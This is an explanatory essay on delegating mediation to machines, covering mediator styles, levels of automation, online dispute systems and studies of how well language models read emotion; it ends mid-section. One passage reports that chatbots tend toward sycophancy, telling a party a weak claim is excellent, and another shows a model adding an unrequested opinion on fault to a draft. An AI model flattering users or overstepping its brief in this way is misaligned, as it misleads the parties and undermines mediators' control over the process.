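# Automating mediation: which emotionally sensitive judgements can be delegated to machines?

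## What does a mediator do, and what would it mean to delegate it?

A mediator is a neutral third party who helps the people or organisations in a dispute, called the parties, reach their own agreement. The mediator has no power to decide the dispute. Separating couples use mediation to divide a household, employers use it to deal with quarrels between colleagues, and companies use it to end contract disputes without a trial. Many countries require people to try mediation before they go to court.

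A mediator has no power to decide the dispute. In arbitration, the parties choose a third party who decides it for them, and in court, a judge they did not choose decides it under the law. In negotiation, the parties deal with each other directly. The Singapore Convention, the United Nations' 2018 treaty on mediated settlements of international commercial disputes, describes the mediator as "lacking the authority to impose a solution". Mediators therefore put great weight on self-determination, the principle that the parties decide freely and with the information they need. They must also be impartial, treating the parties without favour or prejudice.

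A machine mediator is an AI system that does some or all of this work. Today it is usually built around a large language model, a system trained on large amounts of text to read and write ordinary language. Few people would object to a machine doing routine tasks such as booking a room. The difficulty lies in delegating judgements about how the parties feel, when to step in, and whether the process and the settlement are fair, because the rest of the work depends on them.

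### How far may a mediator go?

Mediators disagree about what they may suggest. A facilitative mediator runs the conversation and leaves its content to the parties. The mediator asks questions, draws out what each side needs and helps them compare options. According to the legal newspaper Daily Journal, the mediator makes no recommendation and gives no opinion on the likely outcome of the case. *Styles of Mediation*, an article on the practitioners' website Mediate.com, describes this as the only kind of mediation taught in the 1960s and 1970s.

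An evaluative mediator does give opinions: that a claim is weak, say, or that a judge would probably award less.

Robert Baruch Bush and Joseph Folger set out transformative mediation in 1994. They hold that conflict leaves people self-absorbed and feeling weak, so the mediator tries to help them regain their confidence and understand the other person's point of view. A settlement may follow, but the mediator does not push for one.

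The contrast between facilitative and evaluative mediation owes much to *Understanding Mediators' Orientations, Strategies, and Techniques* (Riskin, 1996), which presented it as a sliding scale. Riskin crossed this with a second scale, from narrow problems (how much one party should pay) to broad ones (how to improve conditions in a whole industry). Mediators have largely forgotten the second scale and turned "evaluative" into a term of abuse, as Irvine (2013) complained in *Has the evaluative label outlived its usefulness?*. *We Should Replace Mediation Models with a Unified Conceptual Framework* (Lande, 2021) went further and called the models misleading. UNCITRAL (2021), the United Nations body for trade law, adopts a common compromise in its notes on international mediation, which say that the mediator may recommend terms if the parties ask. The dispute matters to anyone who builds a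 machine mediator, because a developer whose program proposes a 60–40 split is taking the evaluative side.

### From intake to written agreement

Take an invented couple, Mara and Jon. They are separating, and they disagree about their home, their savings and their dog.

*MedAIting with the Mediators* (Garcia Ayala, Wee and colleagues, 2026) gives a good account of how such a case runs. It draws on interviews with 21 professional mediators, 16 in the United States and five in the United Arab Emirates, held between May 2024 and February 2025. The mediators, who appear under pseudonyms, had between one and 38 years of experience and handled workplace, family, business and small-claims disputes.

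Mara and Jon's mediator would start with perhaps three or four sentences on a referral form. The first job is to reach both of them, collect consent forms and find out whether the case suits mediation, which all 21 interviewees said depends mainly on whether the parties are willing. In a family case, the mediator also meets each person alone to ask about abuse, coercion and anything else that would keep them from speaking freely. The *Model Standards for Family and Divorce Mediation* (2025), from the Association of Family and Conciliation Courts (AFCC) and the American Bar Association, require mediators to continue this screening throughout the mediation. Mediators short of time or money often skip other preparation. In *Automated Mediator for Human Negotiation* (2026), a language model takes over that stage and helps each party get ready for the meeting.

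Once Mara and Jon have agreed to mediate, they settle an agenda and each says what is wrong. Some mediators want both people in one room for this, so that they learn to talk to each other again. Divorce mediators more often go back and forth between two rooms. Caleb, who works in schools and communities, likes to begin by talking to each person in private, because the stated complaint may not be the real one. He gave the example of someone who demands a lower thermostat setting and turns out to be thinking of an uncle who died of pneumonia.

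The next stage is bargaining. Seventeen of the 21 said they rely on open questions, and five on "looping", which means rephrasing a party's point until the party agrees that the mediator has it right. The purpose is to find the reasons behind each party's demands. Mediators teach this with a story about two people who want the same orange. One needs the pulp and the other the rind, so cutting it in half serves both of them badly. Researchers call the scope for such trades "integrative potential". Mara might care most about staying near her work, and Jon about having cash for a new flat, in which case the home and the savings are easier to divide than either of them thinks, though the dog is harder.

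Thirteen of the mediators also use the caucus, a private meeting with one party. People admit things there that they would not admit in front of someone they distrust, and the mediator can ask blunt questions, such as Juan's "Could you actually pay this?" One party may need more private time than the other, and UNCITRAL accepts that fair treatment does not require equal time.

If Mara and Jon reach terms, somebody has to write them down. Eleven of the interviewees linked this stage to written agreements that can go to a court and become binding. Ivy, a family and workplace mediator, said a complicated agreement can take her seven hours to write, for instance when a couple will keep owning a house together and decide years later whether to sell it. AFCC says the mediator should tell both people that an independent lawyer should read the text before they sign, and should offer them time to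 think. One of Ivy's cases reopened a year later because a spouse had not yet managed to see a lawyer and would not sign. Talks can also end in impasse, meaning without agreement, and either party may leave at any time. Some mediators do not count an impasse as failure. Mae, who handles small claims and workplace cases, measures success by whether the two people can afterwards have a "pleasant or neutral relationship".

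### The work that the procedure leaves out

Garcia Ayala and colleagues found three struggles that ran through every stage of mediation. One is unseen work, some of it administrative but much of it emotional, because mediators have to manage the parties' feelings and their own at the same time. "I aim to be the thermostat, not the thermometer," Mae told them.

Mediators also improvise. In the United States they typically train for about 40 hours, and they soon face cases the training didn't cover. Zara, who mediates at work, admitted to breaking rules "if it feels right", once in front of her boss.

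The last is having to guide the parties without authority over them. A mediator cannot order anyone to stay, listen or sign, so they depend on trust and persuasion. Noah, a business mediator, described a lawyer who came to posture. Noah could not throw the lawyer out, or question the lawyer's motives without damaging the trust he had built. He focused instead on the chief executive and the finance director, and tried to keep the lawyer in the background.

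The interviewers also asked the mediators what help they would want from AI. Sixteen of the 21 were interested in a co-mediator that supports a session without taking it over. Ten wanted live notes and suggested questions, eight wanted help with drafting agreements, and six wanted pictures of where the parties stand. Ivy imagined a "tone-meter" that would catch an insult and suggest a civil version. Most of these mediators could imagine AI helping with the sensitive part of the job as well as the paperwork, provided they stayed in charge.

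The interviewees disagreed about how closely AI should be involved in mediation. Sophie, a divorce mediator, would like an AI to tell overconfident people their real chances in court, because she feels unable to say it herself. Lina, who mediates business disputes, had seen talks stall after an AI suggested a settlement figure and the parties fixed on it. She thinks AI could replace judges sooner than mediators. The interviews are good evidence of what mediators' work involves, but they are poor evidence of what a machine can do, because they record the wishes and anecdotes of 21 people, many of them recommended by colleagues, and ended in early 2025, when the models were much weaker. The researchers also sketched three AI agents to meet the needs the interviewees described, and concluded that each would create new work for mediators.

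### "Fine, whatever you want"

Suppose Mara and Jon are now bargaining in a shared chat, with the mediator reading along. Mara sends several sharp messages. She writes that Jon is dragging this out and that he never walked the dog anyway. She tells him that she will keep the home and the dog, and he can have the savings. Jon answers, "fine, whatever you want".

He would type the same four words in any of three situations. He may be relieved, because he cared only about the savings and is glad to stop arguing. He may have given up, and may regret it in a month. Or he may be afraid of what Mara will do if he refuses.

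The mediator must also decide whether to intervene, which means saying or doing something to change the course of the exchange. Staying silent has consequences too, because Mara will take Jon's reply as a yes. Asking Jon a question in the open chat might bring out what he thinks, or embarrass him into repeating himself. Talking to him alone, in a caucus, is safer for him, but Mara may wonder why the mediator wants to do that just after he agreed with her.

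The fairness of the deal includes process fairness, which concerns whether both people were properly heard and treated, and outcome fairness, which concerns whether what each receives is just. The savings might be worth as much as Jon's share of the home, so that the outcome looks balanced even though Jon agreed to it by backing down from a fight. Or the division might be lopsided, but one that Jon has thought about and wants.

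A mediator has to answer all of this within a minute or so, and nobody can mark the answers afterwards against a key.

What Jon feels, what he shows and what an observer takes him to feel can all differ, and the mediator sees only what he shows. Experience does not remove this problem. Ivy, a mediator with 23 years' experience, told Garcia Ayala and colleagues about a half-hour session with a couple that "seemed to go quite well". Afterwards the husband wrote to her that his wife was verbally abusive and that they could not go on together. Ivy said she would not have noticed if he had not told her. Asking people directly helps, but a frightened person has good reason to say that he is fine. A test of how well a machine reads emotion therefore has to compare its answer with the person's own report or an observer's label, and both can be wrong.

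A mediator's timing can't be checked against a correct answer, because nobody can run the same conversation twice and research on many conversations has not produced a rule. *Report of the Task Force on Research on Mediator Techniques* (Wissler, 2017) reviewed 47 studies for the American Bar Association and sorted mediators' actions into seven categories, including pressing the parties, suggesting terms, attending to emotions and using caucuses. None of the seven had clear and uniform effects on settlement, on the parties' relationship and views of the process, or on their lawyers' views. Often as many studies found no effect as found one. Asking the parties for their own solutions tended to help and had no reported ill effects. Private meetings before the mediation helped when the mediator used them to build trust, but had no effect or backfired when the mediator used them to sell a proposal.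 Trying to calm hostility, which is roughly what Jon's mediator would be doing, raised settlement in some studies and lowered it in others. A right move may well exist in a given case, since the studies measured different things in different kinds of dispute, but mediators and developers of machines cannot yet identify it from this research.

Fairness poses a deeper problem, because the parties choose both the outcome and the standard for judging it. Irvine describes a scheme by the law professor Ellen Waldman that classifies mediators by how they treat social and legal norms. Some let the parties choose the norms, so if two neighbours agree that music should stop at ten, that is the rule. Others explain the relevant norms but let the parties ignore them, which Waldman thought typical of divorce. A third group insists that the settlement respect certain norms, as in a discrimination case.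 The interviews show the same split. Sophie thinks it would be overstepping to push a couple towards a particular settlement: "Who am I to be telling them how they should resolve their situation?" Stephen, who also mediates divorces, worked on a husband who "wanted the wife on the street" until the terms were ones Stephen considered fair. The law does not settle what is fair either. Ana, another divorce mediator, has had clients who knowingly gave up what a court would have awarded them to get out of an abusive marriage quickly.

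A mediator who does nothing while Mara threatens Jon has failed on every one of these theories. But competent people disagree about a wide range of less clear cases, and a machine's score on those cases measures how often it agrees with some of those people.

### Three levels of delegation

Delegating a judgement to a machine means letting its answer affect the outcome, to a greater or lesser degree. Engineers have graded degrees of delegation for decades. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) traces the practice to a ten-level scale that Sheridan and Verplank devised for remotely controlled undersea machines. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng et al., 2025) distinguishes five levels by what the human still does. These range from an operator who directs every action to an observer who can only watch and press an emergency switch, but three levels are enough for mediation.

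At the lowest level of delegation, the machine advises a mediator. After Jon replies, it might show the mediator a private note that Jon's messages have been getting shorter. The mediator can ignore the note, and Mara and Jon hear only from the mediator.

At the next level, the machine acts under a person's review. It drafts the message to Jon and sends it either after a mediator approves it or immediately, while a mediator follows the chat and can step in.

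At the highest level the machine acts alone, as in the experiment in *AI Mediators Regulate Emotion and Create Value in Disputes* (2026), where an AI mediator intervened about seven times per dispute. Mara and Jon could still turn down whatever such a machine proposed, but this doesn't replace review, because if Jon is afraid, he is the person least likely to object that the machine has misread him.

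The two upper levels are easy to confuse. Sophie looked forward to a time when mediators would read the transcripts of AI-led sessions and "be summoned only if there's an issue". This sounds like review, but if the machine decides whether there is an issue, it alone makes the most important decision about timing in the case.

The level of automation can differ between judgements. *An Autonomy Aware Metamodel for Human AI Collaboration in Software Engineering* (2026) recounts how Parasuraman and colleagues extended the older scale across four types of function, so that designers can automate one function heavily and another hardly at all. A mediation service could likewise let a machine watch for signs of distress on its own, have it draft interventions for approval, and leave the fairness of the terms to a person. But the judgements depend on one another, so automating one heavily can weaken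 human control over another. If the machine classes Jon's reply as relief, it drafts no question for him, and the mediator who approves its drafts has none to review.

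## Which dispute systems already work without a human mediator?

The systems that have worked longest without a human mediator don't judge feelings. They handle disputes over a single sum of money or an undelivered parcel, where a program can help without detecting whether someone is angry or afraid.

### Blind bidding

In blind bidding, each party enters a figure that the other cannot see, and a program checks whether the two are close enough for a settlement. The method suits claims in which only the amount due is in dispute. The American company Cybersettle patented a version for insurance claims and sued a competitor over it. Cooper (2006), the judge in *Cybersettle, Inc. v. National Arbitration Forum, Inc*, explained how it works. The claimant enters three demands and the insurer three offers, and the program compares them one pair at a time. If the offer is within an agreed range of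 the demand, such as 20%, the claim settles by a formula chosen beforehand, for example by taking the midpoint. Otherwise the program permanently deletes that pair and compares the next.

Suppose a pedestrian who tripped on a broken pavement demands $20,000 and the insurer offers $10,000. The gap is half the demand, so the round fails, and neither side learns the other's figure. In the next round the demand is $14,000 and the offer is $12,000. The $2,000 gap is less than 20 per cent of the demand ($2,800), so the claim settles at the midpoint, $13,000.

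Cybersettle told the court that it had handled over 90,000 transactions and helped settle claims worth over $600 million, or roughly $6,700 per transaction. The company's own figures don't include the number of claims that failed to settle. New York City tried the system in 2004. Government Technology reported that the city planned to enter about 9,000 of the 24,000 claims it received in an average year. They were mostly small injury and damage claims. PropertyCasualty360's *New York City Settling Claims Via The Web* (2004) reported that the city wanted to free its claims analysts for complex claims.

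Splitting the difference lets each party work out the other's bid. A defendant who bid £1,000 and sees the case settle at £1,200 can tell that the claimant bid £1,400. A party who expects a split also has a reason to hold still while the other comes closer. The mediator Graham Ross explained in Infolaw's *Smart settlement* that Smartsettle ONE, a Canadian program, instead favours whichever party has made more effort to settle. Each party moves two flags along a bar, one visible to the other side and one hidden.

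In February 2019 Ross used the program in an English small claim over unpaid course fees, which the Law Gazette put at about £2,000. The claim had been in the court's online system for three months, and a telephone mediation had failed. The parties settled within an hour. This is only one case, and the account comes from Ross, who teaches courses on the program.

Simply Resolved, a British service, charges each side £25. Its chatbot, Molly, takes each party's offer and prompts them to "keep going" if they are far apart, or to bid again if they are close. If that fails, a human mediator takes over. When Legal Futures published *Mediation platform offers warring parties £25 chatbot service*, the service had completed one full mediation, over a commercial debt.

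### Complaints on large marketplaces

Complaints on online marketplaces are easy to sort because the same few keep recurring. In the early 2000s eBay sent disputes between buyers and sellers to a company called SquareTrade. The buyer filled in a form, picking the type of problem from a list and ticking the solutions they would accept. The seller did the same, and if both had ticked the same solution, the dispute was settled.

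If they had not, SquareTrade moved them into an online negotiation with deadlines and little room for free text, a limit that kept the exchange polite. More than 80% of disputes ended in one of these two stages. For the rest, either side could request a human mediator for $29.95. SquareTrade handled millions of disputes in 120 countries before it stopped taking eBay feedback cases in 2008.

The marketplace also had leverage over both sides that a mediator lacks. Sellers wanted good ratings and buyers wanted their money back, so both had a reason to respond. *LLMediator* (Westermann, Savelka and Benyekhlef, 2023) reports that 70% of cases settle in a public system built for Quebec's consumer protection office, 45% while the parties negotiate by themselves and 25% after a mediator joins them. Two of the three researchers work at the laboratory that developed the Quebec system.

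### Divorcing couples and separated parents

The Dutch platform Rechtwijzer was the best-known attempt to resolve relationship disputes online. It began in 2007, and the Dutch Legal Aid Board and HiiL, a justice institute in The Hague, later developed it into a service for divorce. Each partner first answered questions about their needs, their interests and the solutions they had in mind. The couple then worked through model solutions step by step until they had a complete agreement.

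The process still involved people in two ways. Either partner could ask for a mediator, or for someone to decide an issue, and a certified legal professional had to review every agreement for fairness. With Mara and Jon, a reviewer would probably have noticed a lopsided division of the savings, but would have been much less likely to notice fear.

The divorce platform closed in 2017 because too few couples had used it for its income to cover its costs. A start-up, Justice42, continued the idea with a site called Uitelkaar. The platform failed commercially, so we can learn little from its closure about whether couples can divorce well this way. Other software for couples made less progress. Family Winner, an Australian program that divides a household's property by the points each spouse gives to each item, was still available only for private trials when Ross wrote.

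Tools for separated parents are designed to do less, and they have lasted longer. OurFamilyWizard, an American messaging app that some family courts order parents to use, has a feature called ToneMeter that flags hostile wording before a parent sends a message. Newer versions also suggest a calmer wording. The parent decides whether to change anything, and no mediator needs to be present. In August 2025, Britain's Ministry of Justice was developing a more ambitious tool, a chatbot to help parents settle arrangements for their children without going to court, according to Legal Futures' *From dispute resolution to listing*.

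### Systems built on language models

LLMediator, which Westermann and colleagues built on OpenAI's GPT-4, is a useful guide to later developments because it uses the model for three separate tasks.

The first is to rewrite messages. The program checks each message against a list of insults. If it finds one, GPT-4 writes a version meant to keep the content and drop the aggression, and the sender may send that version, edit it or send the original. A word list misses a lot, including Mara's remark that Jon never walked the dog. Westermann and colleagues knew this and left better detection for later, partly because checking every message with GPT-4 would be slow and expensive.

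They judged that the rewritten messages keep what matters in the originals, but one of their own examples suggests otherwise. A person owed $1,000 writes, "You are the worst friend ever, we are done!", and the model rewrites this as "As friends, let's discuss this issue". The sender has just ended the friendship, yet anyone who reads only the rewrite, including a mediator, would think it was intact.

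The second job is to draft messages for a human mediator. When the mediator presses a button, GPT-4 proposes a reply based on the last ten messages and any instruction from the mediator. In a test dispute over a camera that broke in the post, the instruction was only to ask about the camera's model, value and condition. The draft included those questions, but also a statement to the buyer and seller that the packaging was partly responsible. A busy mediator could easily send this unrequested opinion on who was at fault.

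In the third mode, the model sends its message directly to the parties. Westermann and colleagues listed four possible triggers: a long silence, a heated exchange, a fixed number of messages, or a request from a party. They built only the last, so a person still decides when the model intervenes. They called this mode purely experimental and said it needed considerable study before anyone used it. They tested all three modes on a handful of invented disputes, with no real parties and no outside mediators to rate the messages. They also used GPT-4, which is far behind today's models, so its specific errors matter less than the system's design.

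Dyspute.ai, an American company, has since put a machine mediator called Adri on the market. Mediation Magazine's *Meet Adri* describes it through an interview with the founder, Renee Jackson. Adri questions each party privately about what happened and what they want. It then immediately proposes a settlement, whereas a human mediator would usually let the parties bargain first. Both sides vote on the proposal and can see each other's votes, but their comments to Adri stay private. They can then make counteroffers or vote on revised proposals until they agree or give up.

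The first version, launched in March 2025, had no human mediator. Many testers told the company they would be more comfortable with a person somewhere in the process, so it rebuilt the product for professional mediators and relaunched it in January 2026. The mediator can read everything, including the private chats, and gets an alert when someone votes or has been absent for three days. Jackson advises mediators to "just leave it, let it be" when a case is going smoothly. But Jon's case would look smooth, because he answers promptly and votes yes.

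Jackson thinks people are still better than machines at sensing how others feel, and she intends Adri for disputes over withheld deposits and missing refunds. Her pilot projects had only begun to produce data from real cases.

More companies are entering the field. On 4 December 2026, for example, Resolution.inc (2026) announced a platform where businesses, customers and AI agents can settle disputes by agreement and mediation. But most AI in mediation still assists a human mediator, according to *AI Mediation*, from Harvard Law School's Program on Negotiation.

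The same article describes how one such mediator, Myer Sankary, used ChatGPT in a dispute over a broken lease. The landlord wanted $550,000 and the other side would not go above $120,000. Sankary asked ChatGPT for a figure, kept it secret, and got both sides to agree that it would bind them if the talks failed. They went back to bargaining and settled at $270,000, close to ChatGPT's figure of $275,000. The secret figure was useful because the parties wanted to avoid being bound by it. If they had not settled, ChatGPT would in effect have decided the dispute.

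Courts have announced more modest tools. Mothership's *Making small claims at S'pore State Courts* (2025) reported that Singapore's Small Claims Tribunals introduced one in December 2025 that summarises a case so that people without lawyers can see the main issues. The Superior Court of Los Angeles County announced in April 2026 that it would redesign its online dispute system with Stanford Law School and the company ODR.com. It promised "advanced technology" and a "human touch", and did not mention a machine mediator.

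### A machine that drafts decisions

The most prominent AI in private dispute resolution helps to decide disputes rather than mediate them. The American Arbitration Association announced it in *AAA-ICDR AI Arbitrator Now Available for Documents-Only Construction Cases* (2025). The system takes construction cases between two parties who both agree to use it and who argue entirely in writing.

The American Arbitration Association's page *AI Arbitrator* describes a system in which a machine summarises each side's claims and evidence, and the parties correct the summaries. The machine then analyses the main issues and drafts an award, which is the arbitrator's binding decision. A human arbitrator edits the list of issues, comments on the analysis, revises the draft where necessary and issues the award. The association reports that cases finish 20–25% faster and cost at least 35% less. In *Your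 Questions Answered About the AAA AI Arbitrator*, it says that the human arbitrator is responsible for catching the machine's errors and that the system is not yet suited to complex or subjective cases.

This is more human review than most of the mediation systems have, even though the task involves less emotion. The law firm Mayer Brown (2025) pointed out that the limit to documents excludes every case that depends on whether to believe a witness. However, the parties never see the draft award, so they can't tell whether the arbitrator rethought it or merely signed it. This matters because a Canadian decision has already set aside an award for relying too heavily on AI, according to Law360's *AI Use In Arbitration Faces Red-Line Questions*.

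### The chatbot that only one side can see

Parties also use AI in settlement talks on their own initiative. Robert (2026) reported in *More lawyers tackle client AI use before beginning work* that more clients now ask an AI about their legal problem before they start work with a lawyer. In Law360's *How AI Became The 'Backseat Driver' In Settlement Talks*, lawyers complain that this makes cases harder to settle because clients arrive with unrealistic hopes and wrong or irrelevant case law, and second-guess their lawyers more often.

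The lawyers' complaint about unrealistic hopes is plausible, although lawyers are not neutral on this and a client who questions their advice is sometimes right. Language models tend to agree with the user, which researchers call sycophancy. If the injured pedestrian reads in a chatbot's answer that the claim is excellent, he or she may keep the second demand at $20,000, and an offer of $12,000 is then no longer close. Jackson has refused to give Adri a feature that scores the strength of a claim, although mediators have asked for one, because a party might take the score as a guarantee.

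Private use also threatens the confidentiality of the caucus. In December 2026, Kim warned in *What privacy leads must ask before allowing generative AI in settlement* that unvetted AI tools can expose confidential information from a dispute. A mediator may never learn that one party has pasted the other's offer into a chatbot for advice.

### What went to machines first

Small money claims between strangers were automated first because they are numerous and similar, and the parties can settle them by entering a figure or ticking a box. Divorce software came later, with a professional checking the result. People still handle complex claims and cases that depend on a witness's honesty.

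Cost explains this order at least as well as emotion does. People rarely hire a mediator to recover a $400 deposit, so in many of these disputes the automated system did not replace a mediator. Disputes over small sums can also involve strong feelings, as the $1,000 loan between friends shows. Blind bidding could settle that loan in minutes, but it would do nothing for the friendship. Its designers did not build it to notice the friendship, so decades of successful automation provide little evidence about whether a machine could.

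## Can a machine tell how the parties feel?

Current systems are fairly good at predicting how a person's message or face will strike others, but much worse at working out what that person feels, which is what a mediator needs to know about Jon.

### Felt, expressed and perceived emotion

Felt emotion is what a person feels, expressed emotion is what they show, and perceived emotion is what an observer takes them to feel. Suppose Jon is afraid when he types "fine, whatever you want", and Mara thinks he is sulking. His felt emotion is fear, his expressed emotion is something close to indifference, and the emotion Mara perceives is resentment.

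Emotion recognition systems infer a person's emotion from text, voice, face or bodily signals. Developers train and test these systems on labelled examples, so a system's accuracy depends on whose labels it has to match. *Toward Multimodal Emotion Recognition and Generation with Large Language Models* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) lists standard collections of such examples, and observers labelled most of them. For one collection, MELD, three people labelled each of 13,708 clips from the sitcom *Friends*. A system that does well on MELD has learned to match viewers' judgements of actors playing a scene. People label their own emotions mainly in collections of bodily signals, which are small. For one of these, DEAP, 32 volunteers watched music videos while sensors recorded their bodily responses, and then rated how they felt.

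Developers also tend to discard examples that labellers disagree on. FI, a collection of emotional pictures from Flickr and Instagram, contains only the 25.9% of candidates that passed a majority vote. This filtering makes the labels cleaner but removes the ambiguous cases, which are the ones a mediator needs help with.

In *What You Feel Is Not What They See*, El-Tawil, Sampath and Mower Provost (2026) measured how much a model's score depends on who labels the emotion. They trained models on podcast speech that listeners had labelled for valence (how negative or positive the speaker sounds) and activation (how calm or excited). They then tested the models on 273 unscripted monologues whose speakers had rated their own feelings just after talking. Scores run from 0 for no agreement to 1 for perfect agreement. On activation, the speech model WavLM scored 0.48 against observers' labels and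 0.03 against the speakers' own. On valence, the best model scored 0.34 against the speakers' ratings.

The human observers did no better. Their labels for short segments of the monologues scored about zero for activation and 0.30 for valence when compared with the speakers' ratings, so a machine that learns from observers' labels also learns their mistakes.

The models did much better when the subject mattered to the speaker. On the most personal monologues, one language model scored 0.8 on valence. The same model had also labelled which monologues were personal, and the researchers checked only a tenth of its labels, so the result needs to be replicated. It is still encouraging for mediation, because people usually care about what they are disputing, such as a home or a dog. But valence can only separate relief from the two unhappy explanations of Jon's reply, resignation and fear. To tell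 those two apart, a machine would need to judge activation, and agreement on activation was close to zero.

### From signal to label

Software that reads facial expressions locates the face in an image, then either codes the movements of individual muscles or passes the whole image to a neural network trained on labelled faces. Software that analyses voices either measures pitch, loudness and pace or uses a neural network to detect useful patterns in the raw sound. Voice carries more information than words about activation (how calm or agitated someone is), but less about valence (how positive or negative they feel).

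To detect emotion in text, older programs counted emotional words or classified each sentence on its own. A large language model can take in the whole conversation and needs only an instruction in ordinary language. It can return one label or divide a score among several, such as 0.9 anger and 0.1 neutral.

Systems that combine signals have changed in a similar way. Early ones either pooled measurements from face, voice and text before making a prediction, or made a separate prediction from each and averaged the results. Newer multimodal models convert sound and images into the form the language model uses for words, as Shou, Meng and colleagues (2025) explain in *Multimodal Large Language Models Meet Multimodal Emotion Recognition and Reasoning*. This lets one model compare a cheerful sentence with the flat voice that speaks it.

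### What a face gives away

*Emotional Expressions Reconsidered* (Barrett, Adolphs and colleagues, 2019) reviewed studies of adults in several cultures, of infants and children, and of people blind from birth. It found that people scowl when angry and smile when happy more often than chance would predict, but not consistently enough for anyone to diagnose an emotion from the face. A machine could diagnose anger from a scowl only if angry people scowled most of the time and people who scowled were usually angry. People also make the same faces for other reasons, so Jon might scowl on a video call because he is adding up the savings. Many people, and several companies that sell emotion recognition, nevertheless assume that each basic emotion has its own facial expression.

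Researchers have often tested the assumption by asking untrained people to pose the faces they believe they make in generic situations. *Professional actors demonstrate variability, not stereotypical expressions, when portraying emotional states* instead used photographs of professional actors responding to detailed scenarios. Of 13 emotions, the actors portrayed only fear, happiness and surprise with even moderate consistency. People who rated the photographs also judged the emotions differently when they knew the scenario.

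Other researchers think the sceptics have tested too few emotions on too few people. *How emotion is experienced and expressed in multiple cultures* draws on 45,231 facial reactions to 2,185 videos, mostly by viewers in North America, Europe and Japan, and on what the viewers said they had felt. Facial movements predicted at least 12 dimensions of the viewers' reported experience, despite very large differences between individuals. So faces carry information about felt emotion. However, the viewers had little reason to hide their reactions, unlike a party who is bargaining over a home.

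A better defence of the machines is that nobody has to judge a face on its own. Steward, Mewton and colleagues (2025), in *Interactions between faces and visual context in emotion perception*, give the example of a child who sees a parent react to a spider and can take in the parent's posture and the spider as well as the face. *Development and Validation of a Multimodal Emotion Recognition Ability Test* reports that people recognise emotion more accurately from face, voice and body together than from one of these alone. *Opportunities and Challenges for Using Automatic Human Affect Analysis in Consumer Research* suggests that spontaneous reactions in real settings may reveal more than reactions in a laboratory. In mediation, a machine can be given the whole history of the dispute as context.

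Recent multimodal models are useful for recognising emotion, but imprecise. *E3mo-Bench* (Gao, Jia and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-5.4, Claude 4.6 Sonnet and many other models with 12,314 questions about 2,524 videos. On questions about the emotion a single video arouses in viewers, GPT-5.4 scored 67% and Claude 63%, where guessing would score 40%. On questions comparing two videos, they scored 49% and 46%, where guessing would again score 40%. The models performed very differently on emotions that a video arouses and emotions that the people in it show, and they were weak throughout on fine distinctions. The labels came from observers, and the test included no reports from the people on screen about what they felt. GPT-5.4 also helped to draft the labels before people checked them, so its score may be inflated.

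### Reading emotion from text

In a mediation held in a shared chat, the machine has only text to work from. The largest test of whether models can infer self-described emotion from text is EXPRESS, which Shu, Joshi and colleagues (2025) present in *Fluent but Unfeeling*. They collected 33,679 accounts of experiences from Reddit in which the writers had named their own emotion, hid the emotion words, of which there were 251, and asked 14 models to supply them. The models, none of them current, ranged from RoBERTa and Longformer, small systems from 2019 and 2020, through versions of Flan-T5, Llama 3.1, Gemma 2 and GPT-3.5, to GPT-4o, from 2024.

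Without examples, the models found the exact word between 5% and 32% of the time. GPT-4o reached 36% after seeing four similar posts with their answers. This test is harsh because "furious" counts as wrong if the writer put "angry". Shu and colleagues therefore also broke each word into eight basic emotions, plus positive and negative sentiment, and counted an answer as right if all of these matched. GPT-4o's best score on that measure was 44%.

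GPT-4o did about as well on extracts averaging 353 words as on full posts averaging 1,353. Telling models to reason step by step made most of them worse. The stronger models also tended to soften what people had said, replacing "terrified" with "afraid" and "furious" with "angry". A mediator who relied on such a label might think an urgent problem could wait.

Newer models would probably score higher, but better reasoning can't recover what the writer left out. The people in EXPRESS had chosen to write about their feelings at length and under a pseudonym, whereas Jon has written only four words, which Mara will read.

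### What emotion predicts in a dispute

In *Emotionally-Aware Agents for Dispute Resolution*, Rakshit, Hale and colleagues (2025) studied 2,025 role-played disputes in which a buyer and a seller argued by text over a basketball jersey. They had GPT-4o divide each message among anger, fear, sadness, joy, surprise, compassion and neutral. GPT-4o was clearly better than T5, an older classifier, which had labelled "I have proof, and you're not willing to look at it" as joy.

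Afterwards, each participant rated the outcome, the fairness of the process, the relationship with the other party, and their feelings about themselves. On average, GPT-4o's emotion labels accounted for 27% of the variation in these ratings, compared with 11% for T5's. GPT-4o's labels accounted for almost half of the variation in buyers' ratings of the process and the relationship. The comparable figure in an earlier study of negotiations, where people were making a deal and had no grievance to settle, was about 5%.

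These figures describe a fit after the event, because the labels cover the whole conversation, including the part where the parties could see how it would end. But some of the pattern appeared early. Buyers usually began angrier than sellers. If the seller answered with anger, both grew angrier and the talks tended to fail, but the buyer's anger faded if the seller stayed calm. Sellers in the disputes that settled also showed more compassion from the start. A machine that detects returned anger would therefore be detecting a sign that the talks may fail.

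GPT-4o's anger labels also correlated with the frustration the parties reported, at 0.54. The correlation for sadness was only 0.16. For fear it was 0.36, but nobody had asked the participants whether they were afraid. Some of what GPT-4o labelled as fear was ordinary worry about a purchase, such as "What if the shirt has been damaged?"

### Anger is easier to find than fear

James Hale and Jonathan Gratch checked a newer model's labels against people's for *AI Mediators Regulate Emotion and Create Value in Disputes*, their experiment with an AI mediator in the same jersey dispute. They picked 50 messages from human sellers and recruited 255 online workers. The workers saw the conversation up to each message and divided 100 points among the possible emotions. Each message got about five human ratings. GPT-4.1's ratings correlated with the human average as follows:

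| Emotion | Correlation with human ratings |
|---|---|
| Anger | 0.58 |
| Compassion | 0.44 |
| Neutral | 0.39 |
| Joy | 0.32 |
| Sadness | 0.10 |
| Fear | 0.03 |

The raters were observers, so this tests perceived emotion, which ought to be easier to detect than felt emotion. The test is also small, and with 50 messages the true correlation for fear could plausibly be as high as 0.3. A seller arguing over a refund has little to be afraid of, and if the raters disagreed about fear, no machine could have matched their average. But if fear is that hard for anyone to see in text, a mediator working by chat would also struggle to see it.

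Poor recognition of fear and sadness matters more in mediation than poor recognition of anger would. A mediator hardly needs software to notice an angry party like Mara. Frightened or despairing people often go quiet and give way, which looks like progress. If Jon stops arguing, Mara's anger will probably subside too, and a system that measures success by falling anger will record his surrender as an improvement. The mistake is also hard to correct, because a concession can end the talks.

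### How well do people do?

It would be unfair to reject machines for failing at something people can't do either. Li, Zhou and colleagues compared the two most directly in *Can Third-parties Read Our Emotions?* (2025). They collected 729 posts from 123 social media users, who labelled each of their own posts with the emotions it expressed, chosen from a list of 27, or as "neutral". Six strangers then labelled each post, as did five language models from 2023 and 2024, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

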